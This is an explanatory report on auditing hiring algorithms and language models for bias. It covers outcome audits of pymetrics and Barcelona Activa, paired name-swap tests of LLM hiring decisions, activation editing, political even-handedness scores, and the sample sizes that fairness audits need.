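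Many of these applications would have had the same result without the gap. If the models had recommended Black applicants as often as the most successful group in each of these positions, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward. The same change for Asian applicants, in the positions with adverse impact on them, would have advanced another 29,320. The gap for Black applicants averaged 29 percentage points, and closing it would raise their pooled selection rate from 52.5% to about 60%, slightly above the white rate. The disadvantage was therefore severe in a minority of positions, but pooling all positions made it look small.

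Stanford HAI illustrates the effect with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that this was roughly the pattern they found. But only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants, so few jobs could have had gaps as large as the worst ones in the opposite direction. The large gaps were more likely diluted by many positions with small gaps or modest ones in the other direction.

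### Two kinds of impact ratio

The average impact ratio for Black applicants, 0.839, is lower than the ratio of the pooled rates, 52.5/58.3 = 0.90, because the researchers compared each group with the most successful group in each position, then averaged across positions. White applicants had the highest pooled rate, but their average is 0.962 because other groups did better in some positions.

The two invented jobs show the same pattern. The ratios for Black applicants are 0.67 and 1.00, which average 0.83, and those for white applicants are 1.00 and 0.83, which average 0.92. The ratio of the pooled rates is 0.91 for Black applicants and 1.00 for white applicants.

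An average ratio below 1 can occur without bias. Even if a model treated four groups identically, chance would usually put one of them slightly ahead in each position, and the other three would have ratios below 1. For the same reason, the z-test gives false positives somewhat too often when the auditor picks the comparison group after seeing the rates.

Averages can also hide gaps within an occupation. In computer and mathematical jobs, Black applicants had an average ratio of 0.809, just above the warning line, but about one position in six showed adverse impact on them after the correction. Their average was 0.937 in sales and 0.646 in architecture and engineering, though that last figure covers only eight positions.

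### What pymetrics had already tested

These results are surprising because pymetrics checks every model for adverse impact before an employer can use it. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes the procedure. The company keeps a separate test group, typically more than 10,000 people from its database, with equal proportions from each protected group. Its software tries different combinations of features from the games to find a model that predicts well and has little adverse impact on the test group. The model must have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 at two different cutoffs. If no model passes, pymetrics doesn't deploy one.

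In 2020 Wilson and colleagues audited this procedure, with funding from pymetrics. They read the source code and confirmed that it applied the four-fifths rule correctly. They also tried to get a biased model through using manipulated data about an employer's staff, but failed. They did not audit the company's yearly checks on models already in use.

A model can pass the first check and fail later because applicants for a particular job may differ from the people in the test group. Suppose a model rewards quick reactions, and the Black and white people in the test group react equally quickly. If a firm's Black applicants are older on average than its white applicants, they may react more slowly and receive fewer recommendations. Neither team tested whether such differences explain the gaps.

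The company's researchers had also analysed real decisions and found no gaps that would prompt scrutiny under US law. Bommasani and colleagues point out that this analysis reported only aggregate results, and Bana told Smith that it covered far fewer positions, some of them overseas. The two teams' results are compatible, since Bommasani's team also found that the pooled rates passed.

Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*).

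The models may have changed since 2022, when the study's data end. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* includes an audit of decisions from 2024, in which Black applicants had a pooled rate of 59.0%, compared with 57.1% for white applicants. This could be a real improvement, but the audit again pooled the positions, so large gaps may remain in some of them. It also left out 317,513 applicants of unknown race, about two-thirds of the total. The company tells clients in its introduction that the results "indicate that our assessments are fair", but the audit states that it did not certify the model as "bias-free".

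Missing answers also limit the independent study, since about 60% of applicants didn't give their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated total adverse impact, because many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the true gaps between racial groups could be larger or smaller than the measured ones if applicants who gave their race differ from those who didn't.

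US standards provide a consistent measure for all the positions, but US law won't apply to many of them. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, and more than half gave no country. The study also covers a single vendor with an unusual method, so its figures may not apply to software that reads résumés.

### Repeated rejection

Impact ratios don't show whether the same people are rejected repeatedly. Among people who applied for four pymetrics positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, the share would have been about 3%. One reason for the difference is that pymetrics reuses applicants' game results for 330 days, so a second application in that period is judged on the same results. In addition, 42 models served more than one employer.

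Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, repeated rejections were no more common than would be expected if employers decided independently. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters designed the résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak candidate can be rejected everywhere even if employers decide independently. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' ability.

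In a simulation, 495 pymetrics models scored 939 applicants. Every applicant received recommendations from at least 52 models. But when the simulated applicants chose among jobs related to those they had actually applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from every job below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 applications would have been enough.

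### Even at the end, uneven on the way

An auditor who looks only at final results can miss gaps at earlier stages. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examines Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, which finds candidates for employers. The data cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

The process has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst, who turns the requirements into filters and search terms. The analyst searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, which returns matching profiles. The analyst chooses a shortlist and sends it to the employer, who makes the final decision.

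Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply that women's hiring rate was about 93% of men's, above the four-fifths threshold. This result is uncertain because the agency doesn't systematically collect data on what happens after it sends a shortlist. But women were at a clear disadvantage in shortlisting for some kinds of vacancy.

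| Vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men for part-time or badly paid jobs, but worse for full-time or better-paid ones. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted, whereas in healthcare their share rose by 4.9 percentage points. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men were shortlisted.

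The large gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, with p-values below 0.001 for the salary and full-time results. These p-values may be too small, because the chi-square test treats every pairing as independent even though the same candidate can appear in many pairings. The four-fifths rule makes the results for the two higher salary bands look more different than they are. One is just below the threshold and the other just above it, but women are at a disadvantage in both.

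A selection rate can't detect problems affecting people who never enter the hiring process. Candidates aged 55 and over were absent from the data, although they made up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce. Galdón-Clavell couldn't determine whether they had never registered, had been excluded by searches or employers' requirements, or had been lost during data preparation.

An audit's result also depends on its date. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates was about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and less than 1.3 points in 2022. This change is hard to interpret because the overall rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%, and a gap in percentage points tends to shrink when both rates fall, even if their ratio stays the same. The ratio probably improved too, since halving both rates would have left a gap of more than 3 points.

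### Whether a gap is justified, and what caused it

A model that recommends 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants may be rewarding a style of play that has nothing to do with the job. Or it may be measuring a necessary skill that fewer of the Black applicants have. The employer may also have recently advertised at a historically Black college and attracted many students without experience, which would lower the selection rate for Black applicants with no change in the model. The record of decisions could look the same in all three cases.

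According to Brookings, the US ban on unintended discrimination applies where the effect is "unjustified or avoidable". Bommasani and colleagues couldn't judge whether the gaps they found were either. They had no independent measure of which applicants would do the job well or how accurately the models predicted it, and they didn't know whether pymetrics could have built equally useful models with smaller gaps. Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

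They couldn't establish the cause either. Bana told Smith, "There is no causal evidence in our paper." The models don't receive an applicant's name or race, and Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. In one game, players pop balloons to show how much risk they will take, and people who have lived in poverty may play more cautiously than people who have always had enough money. The training data could also contribute, since each model learns from an employer's current staff, who may not be very diverse.

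In Barcelona there were even more possible causes, because employers, analysts and software all influenced the shortlist. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of whether they did. The vendor did not disclose how its software ranks people. Education may also play a part. Candidates in several categories of higher education were about 40% less likely to be shortlisted than high-school graduates, and women were a majority in some of those categories. A preference against overqualified candidates could therefore lower women's chances even if no one considered their sex. Galdón-Clavell had no data on skills or experience to help separate these explanations.

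Bana recommends that employers collect better data by letting a random sample of applicants through the first stage, whatever their scores, and seeing how they fare. If those with low scores do just as well as those with high scores, the screening is hard to justify. Finding the cause of a gap requires an experiment on the model. An auditor with access to pymetrics' models, for example, could alter the record of how someone played the balloon game and see whether the recommendation changed.

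## What do tests that change only a person's identity find in language models?

The paired test, in which an auditor changes one attribute and compares the decisions, comes from economists' studies of human employers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Some had names common among white Americans, such as Emily, and others had names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). A later experiment with about 83,000 applications to large US companies found a gap of 1.6 points between applications to the same employer.

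An employer who received the same résumé twice would notice, so these researchers had to vary other details and compare averages. A language model keeps no memory between separate requests, so an auditor can send it the same document under two names.

### Counting the flips

Gao and colleagues applied the test to 14 language models. They collected about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. They told each model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one profile at a time, and asked for a yes-or-no decision. They set the models to give their most likely answer every time, because a model that picks its words partly at random can change its decision even when the name stays the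 same.

The next step is to sort the pairs by their two decisions. Suppose 1,000 pairs give these results:

| | Black name forwarded | Black name rejected |
|---|---|---|
| White name forwarded | 440 | 60 |
| White name rejected | 30 | 470 |

The model forwards 50% of the white names and 47% of the Black names. This 3-point gap comes entirely from the 90 pairs in which the decision flipped, since the decisions matched in the other 910.

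McNemar's test calculates how easily chance could split the flips so unevenly. If the names made no difference on average, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b flips one way and c the other,

z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = (60 − 30)/√90 ≈ 3.2.

Chance alone would produce a z this far from zero about once in 600 audits. Gao and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c, which gives a z of 3.1 here.

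Pairing the applications makes the test much more sensitive. If the 2,000 applications had come from unrelated people, the test used in outcome audits would give a z-score of only 1.3 for the same two rates, too low to rule out chance.

In the real data, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, forwarded only the white name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.1% of the 24,024 pairs, and z is above 13.

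The gap can be much smaller than the share of decisions that change with the name. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, changed its decision in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, but most of these changes cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3.0 points in favour of Black names. Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with race, since any change of name might alter a borderline decision. An auditor can estimate how many by also swapping one white name for another and one Black name for another.

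Comparing two names doesn't show whether the model rewards one or penalizes the other. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) therefore included résumés with no name. A fast version of Google's Gemini gave an underqualified candidate lower scores with a man's or a woman's name than with no name. A test that compared only men with women could easily have missed this.

### Adding a real company to the prompt

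In earlier paired tests with short, simple prompts, telling the model not to discriminate often removed any gap. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this still worked with prompts more like those an employer might write.

Researchers took 111 résumés of information technology workers, gave each a name and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and asked language models whether to interview the candidate. Each prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement that warned against favouring any group. Averaged over the four instructions, the racial gap in interview recommendations was less than 2 percentage points in all four open models tested.

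The researchers then added a company's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Three leading commercial models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for brief reasoning before the answer removed the gap in the commercial models, but the gap returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest average gap was 12 points, and it reached 15 with some individual anti-bias instructions.

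Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, though the gaps between women and men were generally smaller. The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the passages from Meta's careers page that praise diversity and might have explained the direction. They also appeared when the researchers used material from Palantir instead.

The models' explanations did not reveal this. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's identity changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. It accepted an IT specialist with a military background under the name Tamika Williams, saying the skills were transferable. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, citing, among other reasons, a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

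The models also showed bias when résumés had no names. In another test, Karvonen and Marks took anonymized résumés and added a line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory, which are in the same cities and have broadly comparable academic standing.

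These prompts were still simpler than real hiring. Most had no detailed job description, and all the résumés came from one field. But the results show that a model can pass a paired test and then fail it with the same résumés once someone adds a few paragraphs about the employer to the prompt.

### Editing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the gaps by altering the open models' activations, which requires white-box access. They ran each model on invented scenarios about people of different races and sexes, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference between two groups' averages. They then adjusted for how much each activation normally varies, which gave them one direction for race and another for sex.

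Let u be one of these directions, scaled to length 1, and let v be the model's activations at some word of an application. The product v·u measures how far the activations lean towards one group or the other. If m is the midpoint between the two groups' averages, the edit replaces v with

v′ = v − (v·u − m)u.

Suppose texts about white people average 4 along the race direction and texts about Black people average −2. The edit sets every application to the midpoint, 1, whatever name is on it. The researchers did this for both directions at every word and in every layer of the model.

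The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. The edit also reduced the gaps caused by colleges, even though the scenarios used to find the directions didn't rely on those colleges. This is some evidence that the models were reacting to race and not to prestige or another feature of the colleges.

The edit had side effects. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. With realistic prompts, the share of candidates that Gemma 3 12B accepted rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising the lower group would add only 6 points to the average, so the edit probably made this model more lenient in general.

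### Why studies disagree about who benefits

*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by a Wharton research initiative, found smaller gaps in the same direction. It used résumés and transcribed video interviews from 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a large public school district. The researchers made eight versions of each application, covering four racial groups and two sexes. Eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated the versions from 1 to 5.

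The models rated women and non-white candidates slightly higher. According to the study's supplemental material, this corresponds to hiring rates that differ by a few percentage points, with the largest differences at the strictest cutoffs.

The first version of the study, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), shows why the researchers needed a paired test. They first calculated impact ratios for the real applicants from GPT-3.5's ratings. When only a rating of 5 counted as success, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants. When a 4 was enough, white applicants did better, and when a 3 was enough, the groups were about level. These estimates were imprecise, and nobody knew whether the groups were equally qualified.

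Other work from 2024 found the opposite racial preference. In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024), GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 chose among candidates' names for 40 occupations. GPT-3.5 chose white women's names most often in 28 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas de León, Haim and Nyarko, 2025; first appeared in 2024) found that names associated with Black women led to the worst outcomes across 42 prompt templates.

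Differences between models explain part of the disagreement. When Gao and colleagues gave all 14 models the same prompts and applications, only GPT-3.5 favoured white names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four had no clear gap. Results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men, while ten of the twelve later models with results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no clear gap for race or sex.

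Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between model generations, but their only model from before 2024 was GPT-3.5. In the Wharton study, GPT-3.5 favoured women and non-white candidates, though the two teams may have used different versions. A model's age can't fully explain the direction of its bias if the same model family produces opposite results in different tests.

The task also matters, since models can favour women when choosing whom to interview and men when estimating pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in versions for women and men from six racial or ethnic groups. All five gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average.

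Part of the salary gap came from wording. The male versions of the résumés used words such as "decisive", while the female versions used words such as "empathetic". The researchers varied wording and identity separately on 300 of the résumés and tested them on four models, each in two roles. The male wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert with fairness training.

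The results reversed again in a study of mortgage decisions, whose abstract Public Citizen reprinted. Models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. This held across several generations of models from three companies. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals.

Changing the prompt has mostly changed the size of the gaps. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, company details changed the size but not which group benefited. The Wharton researchers reworded the prompt, removed the interviews, moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia and told the model to follow EEOC guidance. None of these changes made much difference, though the researchers tried them only on GPT-3.5. Salinas de León and colleagues removed the gaps by including numbers relevant to the decision. Descriptive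 details had inconsistent effects and sometimes made the gaps larger.

The best explanation so far is that changing either the model or the task can reverse a gap. Measuring how much each contributes would require testing the same models on all of these tasks. An employer therefore can't rely on a published result for a different model or a different kind of decision.

Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the preference for women and minorities comes from post-training, the later stage of training in which companies teach a model how to behave, including to avoid discrimination. The change after GPT-3.5 fits this idea, but neither they nor Gao and colleagues compared a model before and after post-training.

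### Politicians, countries and companies

Auditors can also swap other kinds of names. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) swapped the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries. They tested 16 open models in English, Russian and Chinese and collected 1.9 billion data points.

The researchers had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentences for each of twelve tasks, such as judging credibility or financial risk, with a blank for the name. Each sentence was supposed to contain enough information to determine the right label. For example, if a country's funding claims collapsed when partners asked for proof, the right label is "not credible", whether the country is Sweden or Algeria.

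For each name and sentence, they used the model's probabilities to calculate an expected score s, which is higher when the model leans towards favourable labels. They then compared this with the scores of all the other names in the same sentence:

δ = (s − μ)/σ,

where μ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Averaging δ over the sentences gives the name's bias score. A positive score means the name attracts more favourable labels than the average name does.

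| Subject | More favourable labels | Less favourable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians, by position | Left and centre (+0.040) | Right and far right (−0.052) |
| Politicians, by sex | Women (+0.075) | Men (−0.019) |
| Countries | Western industrialized (+0.277) | Global South (−0.053) |
| Companies | Western (+0.045) | Global South (−0.023) |

Individual scores varied much more. Jacinda Ardern scored +0.55 and Donald Trump −0.87, while Sweden scored +0.62 and North Korea −1.26. Among companies, Google had the highest score, +0.82, and the Venezuelan state oil company PDVSA had the lowest, −0.59. Defence, pharmaceutical and real estate companies also scored below average.

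Averaging over tasks can hide a bias that changes direction from one task to another, just as pooling jobs can in an outcome audit. Israel averaged +0.149 on three tasks but −0.427 when the models had to identify breaches of international law. Financial companies scored well on product quality but badly on regulatory violations. Far-right politicians scored low overall but slightly higher than others on leadership.

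Scores were less extreme in Russian and Chinese than in English, but the general pattern was the same. Russian and Chinese names did worse in their own languages than in English. Larger models had stronger biases than smaller ones. Models trained to follow instructions had slightly weaker biases than their base models, but in the same directions. Post-training may have reversed racial preferences in hiring, but it doesn't seem to have reversed the biases here.

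These scores are harder to interpret than a count of flips. Dividing by σ puts every sentence on the same scale, whether changing the name shifts the model's answer a little or a lot, so the scores measure how consistently a model prefers some names to others but not how many labels would change. Real names also have reputations, which a model might reasonably use if a sentence leaves any doubt about the answer. The Japanese power company TEPCO, for example, scored low, perhaps because of the Fukushima nuclear disaster.

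The invented sentences seem to be a good substitute for real ones. When the researchers repeated the test with real texts, including news and social media posts, the two sets of scores correlated at between 0.74 and 0.98 for two versions of Llama 3. They didn't test closed commercial models such as GPT or Gemini, because 1.9 billion data points would have cost too much.

### Arguing both sides

AI companies use a different kind of pair to test for political bias. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has reported results from a "Paired Prompts" method for its models since February 2025 and later automated the method. In an example from eWeek, one prompt might ask the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens American healthcare, and the other might ask it to argue that the law weakens American healthcare. The automated test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, according to Stephen's Lighthouse.

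The two answers are supposed to differ, so the auditor can't just count how often the answer changes. A grader judges whether the model put equal effort into both. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would count against the model. The test also measures whether the model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses to answer.

In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported these scores for even-handedness from Anthropic's evaluation:

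| Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 66% |

Anthropic both designed the test and trained Claude to be even-handed, so Claude's high score is less informative than an outsider's result would be. OpenAI used its own test to find that GPT-5 was less biased than its earlier models. A company that wants a good score has some freedom in what to measure because there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", as Anthropic conceded in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

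Equal effort isn't always the right standard either. On a question of fact, a model that argues both sides equally well may mislead the reader. A model can also write equally good essays for the left and the right but judge the same sentence more harshly when it names a right-wing politician. Only a test like Elbouanani and colleagues' would detect that bias.

### What else changes with the name

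Keita and colleagues point out that a name can suggest someone's income, education and citizenship as well as their race. It can also suggest age, because names go in and out of fashion. If the Black names on an auditor's list are more common in poor families than the white ones, a gap between the groups might reflect class rather than race. Using many names prevents one unusual name from distorting the result, and Gaebler and colleagues found that individual names had little effect beyond the group they signalled. But a longer list doesn't help if most of the names for one group suggest poverty, so the auditor needs Black and white names from families with similar incomes.

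The model might also fail to recognize the group. When Gaebler and colleagues asked the models to state each candidate's race and sex, most of the answers matched what the researchers intended. In a similar check by Keita and colleagues, four models recognized at least 98.5% of the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the white ones. When they failed, they usually answered that they couldn't tell. A test of these models that compared a Black candidate with a white one may therefore have compared a Black candidate with someone of unknown race.

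Changing only the name can also produce an odd application, such as one from a man who captained a women's rugby team. A model may react to the contradiction rather than to the applicant's sex. To avoid this, Gaebler and colleagues removed colleges, titles and mentions of a husband or wife before adding new names. They then randomly assigned each applicant one of three similar Texas universities.

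This makes the pairs cleaner, but it removes proxies that might disadvantage real applicants. Gaebler and colleagues found that hiding names, pronouns and other obvious signs barely changed the impact ratios for real applicants, and that a simple program could still predict race and sex from what remained. Some proxies may even disadvantage a group that names help. Keita and colleagues cite a study in which African American English led models to suggest less prestigious jobs.

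In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) removed names from about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs and had nine language models score them. A name test would be useless here because the models saw no names. Each model's lowest racial impact ratio fell between 0.64 and 0.81. GPT-4o scored 77% of Asian candidates at or above its cutoff, compared with 69% of white, 66% of Black and 59% of Native American candidates.

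The gaps could come from real differences in qualifications, proxies such as college, or both. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and compared the language models with the company's own product, which scored 0.96 on the same measure.

The auditor in a paired test must also choose in advance which attribute to vary, although researchers have begun to automate this choice. Nearly all the hiring tests in this section varied race or sex, which AI companies have worked hard to stop their models from using. Karvonen and Marks argue that if even these biases return so easily, models probably have many others that have received less attention.

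The auditor also has to choose the right context, since the same résumés and names produced a gap of 2 points with one prompt and 11 with another. Testing every combination of 20 attributes, 10 job descriptions and 5 prompts would take 1,000 tests, and at a 5% significance threshold about 50 of them would be false alarms in an unbiased model.

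## How many cases does an audit need before finding nothing means anything?

Suppose a screening model forwards 60% of men and about 45% of women. The women's impact ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. But if only 300 men and 30 women have applied, a z-test comparing the two rates gives z = 1.6, below the 1.96 needed for significance, and the auditor may report no significant difference. At the same rates with 600 men and 60 women, z rises to 2.2 and the same auditor will report a bias.

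The smaller audit didn't show that the model treats women and men alike. A confidence interval gives the range of true gaps that fit the data. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed gap. The standard error is √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂], where p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. Here the interval is 15 points plus or minus 19, so the data fit anything from a 4-point advantage for women to a 34-point advantage for men.

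An auditor can calculate in advance the risk of missing a real gap. If the true gap is 15 points, an audit of 300 men and 30 women has a statistical power of about 36%, so it will miss the bias nearly two times in three. To reach the usual target of 80% power, the auditor would need about 950 men and 95 women.

### Calculating the sample

Small gaps require much larger samples. For two separate groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

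n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²,

where d is the gap the auditor wants to be able to detect. At 5% significance z_α is 1.96, and at 80% power z_β is 0.84. For selection rates of 50% and 47%, n is 2.80² × 0.499 / 0.03², or about 4,350 people in each group. Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a gap of one point instead of three takes about 39,000.

In a paired test, if f is the share of pairs in which the decision flips, the number of pairs needed is approximately

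n = (z_α + z_β)² × f / d².

If 10% of pairs flip, the auditor needs about 870 pairs to detect a 3-point gap. Gao and colleagues' 24,024 pairs of job applications would be enough to detect a gap of about 0.6 points at the same flip rate. Their failure to find a clear racial gap in four of their models is therefore informative.

Testing many attributes raises the number of cases an audit needs. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 attributes, each test uses a significance level of 0.25%, which raises z_α to 3.02.

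| Audit for a 3-point gap | One attribute | 20 attributes, Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate groups | 4,350 people in each | 8,300 people in each |
| Paired test, 10% of pairs flip | 870 pairs | 1,660 pairs for each attribute |

An auditor with records of real decisions can sort the same people by each attribute in turn, but a paired test needs new pairs for every attribute, about 33,000 pairs in all. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction usually needs fewer cases.

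Some measures of bias have no simple formula for sample size. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) uses simulation for one of these. It generates many artificial datasets with a known bias, runs the test on each, and counts how often the test detects the bias. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) instead measures a model's bias by how few cases an auditor would need to detect it.

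### Small groups at the intersections

A model can disadvantage older Black women while its overall results for women, Black applicants and older applicants look acceptable. Checking for this requires dividing applicants into much smaller groups. A pool of 2,000 applicants might include 240 Black applicants, 120 Black women and 24 Black women over 50. If about half of all applicants succeed, comparing these 24 women with everyone else has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least about 29 percentage points. The same chance of detecting a 3-point gap would require about 2,200 Black women over 50, or more than 180,000 applicants if their share of the pool stayed the same.

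Some groups are too small for an audit to show any disadvantage. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates this limit. If a model rejects half of all applicants, an auditor needs to see at least 9 rejections in a group of 10. If it rejects 90%, even a group whose members were all rejected needs at least 35 people. The probability of 35 rejections in a row by chance is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, which is the most that a two-sided 5% test allows in either direction.

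Ferrara and colleagues use an ordinary confidence interval for large groups and a Bayesian interval for small ones. For the Bayesian interval, they start by treating all selection rates as equally plausible, update this with the data, and report the range that contains 95% of the resulting probability. They tried both methods on 20 random divisions of COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset. For one small group, a fixed limit of 10 points indicated bias in roughly half of the divisions, while their test showed no demonstrable bias in any of them. This consistency is not evidence that the model was fair to the group, because a test with very little power would also repeatedly fail to detect bias.

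Another remedy is to pool information across groups. *MESD* (2026), which compares how stable a model's explanations are for different groups, replaces each group's average with

w × (group average) + (1 − w) × (overall average), where w = n/(n + λ).

The auditor chooses λ, which sets how many people a group needs before its own data dominate the estimate. The same formula works for selection rates. If the model selected 6 of the 24 women (25%) and half of all applicants, a λ of 50 gives an estimate of 42% for women. Pulling the estimate toward the overall rate prevents a few unlucky decisions from looking like a large bias, but it can make a real bias against a small group look minor.

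Even identifying the worst-treated group can be unreliable. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) trained models on US census data and left out any group with fewer than 25 people in the test data. When Tomar repeated the process with a different random seed, which also changed the sample, the combination of race and sex with the lowest accuracy changed 58% of the time.

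### Putting the burden on the model

An ordinary significance test assumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, so a company with something to hide benefits from a small sample. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) calls this the optimist's approach and contrasts it with a pessimist's, which assumes that the model is unfair. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) and *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) test whether a gap exceeds a set tolerance, to avoid flagging trivial gaps in large samples. But both still assume that the gap is within the tolerance until the data show otherwise, so a biased model can still pass when the sample is small.

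An equivalence test presumes that the gap between groups is too large until the data show otherwise. Drug regulators use it to establish that two medicines work alike, and Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, apply it to insurance. The auditor sets a tolerance in advance and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap. The level is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at 5%. The model passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information". The audit of 300 men and 30 women would get that verdict with a 3-point tolerance, because its interval runs from about −1 to 31 points. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends a similar verdict, "underpowered", for tests on a model's internal activity.

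When selection rates are near 50%, an audit with a 3-point tolerance needs about 4,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of passing a model with no gap. If the true gap is 1 point, it needs about 7,700 in each group, and if the gap is 2 points, about 31,000. A company whose model is only just acceptable may never have enough applicants to prove it.

Huang and Hooker used an equivalence test on the prices that 34 car insurers in Illinois quoted for one standard driver in 923 ZIP codes. They adjusted for average claims in each area and for whether it was in Chicago. To pass, an insurer had to keep the gap between mostly non-white and other areas within both the four-fifths rule and 5% of the average premium, or $18.51 a year. All 34 failed, with gaps of $34 to $158. The insurer with the smallest gap charged only 9% more in the mostly non-white areas and would have passed under the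 four-fifths rule alone. An ordinary significance test also flagged all 34. The industry disputes that average claims capture each insurer's risk, and Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of the method.

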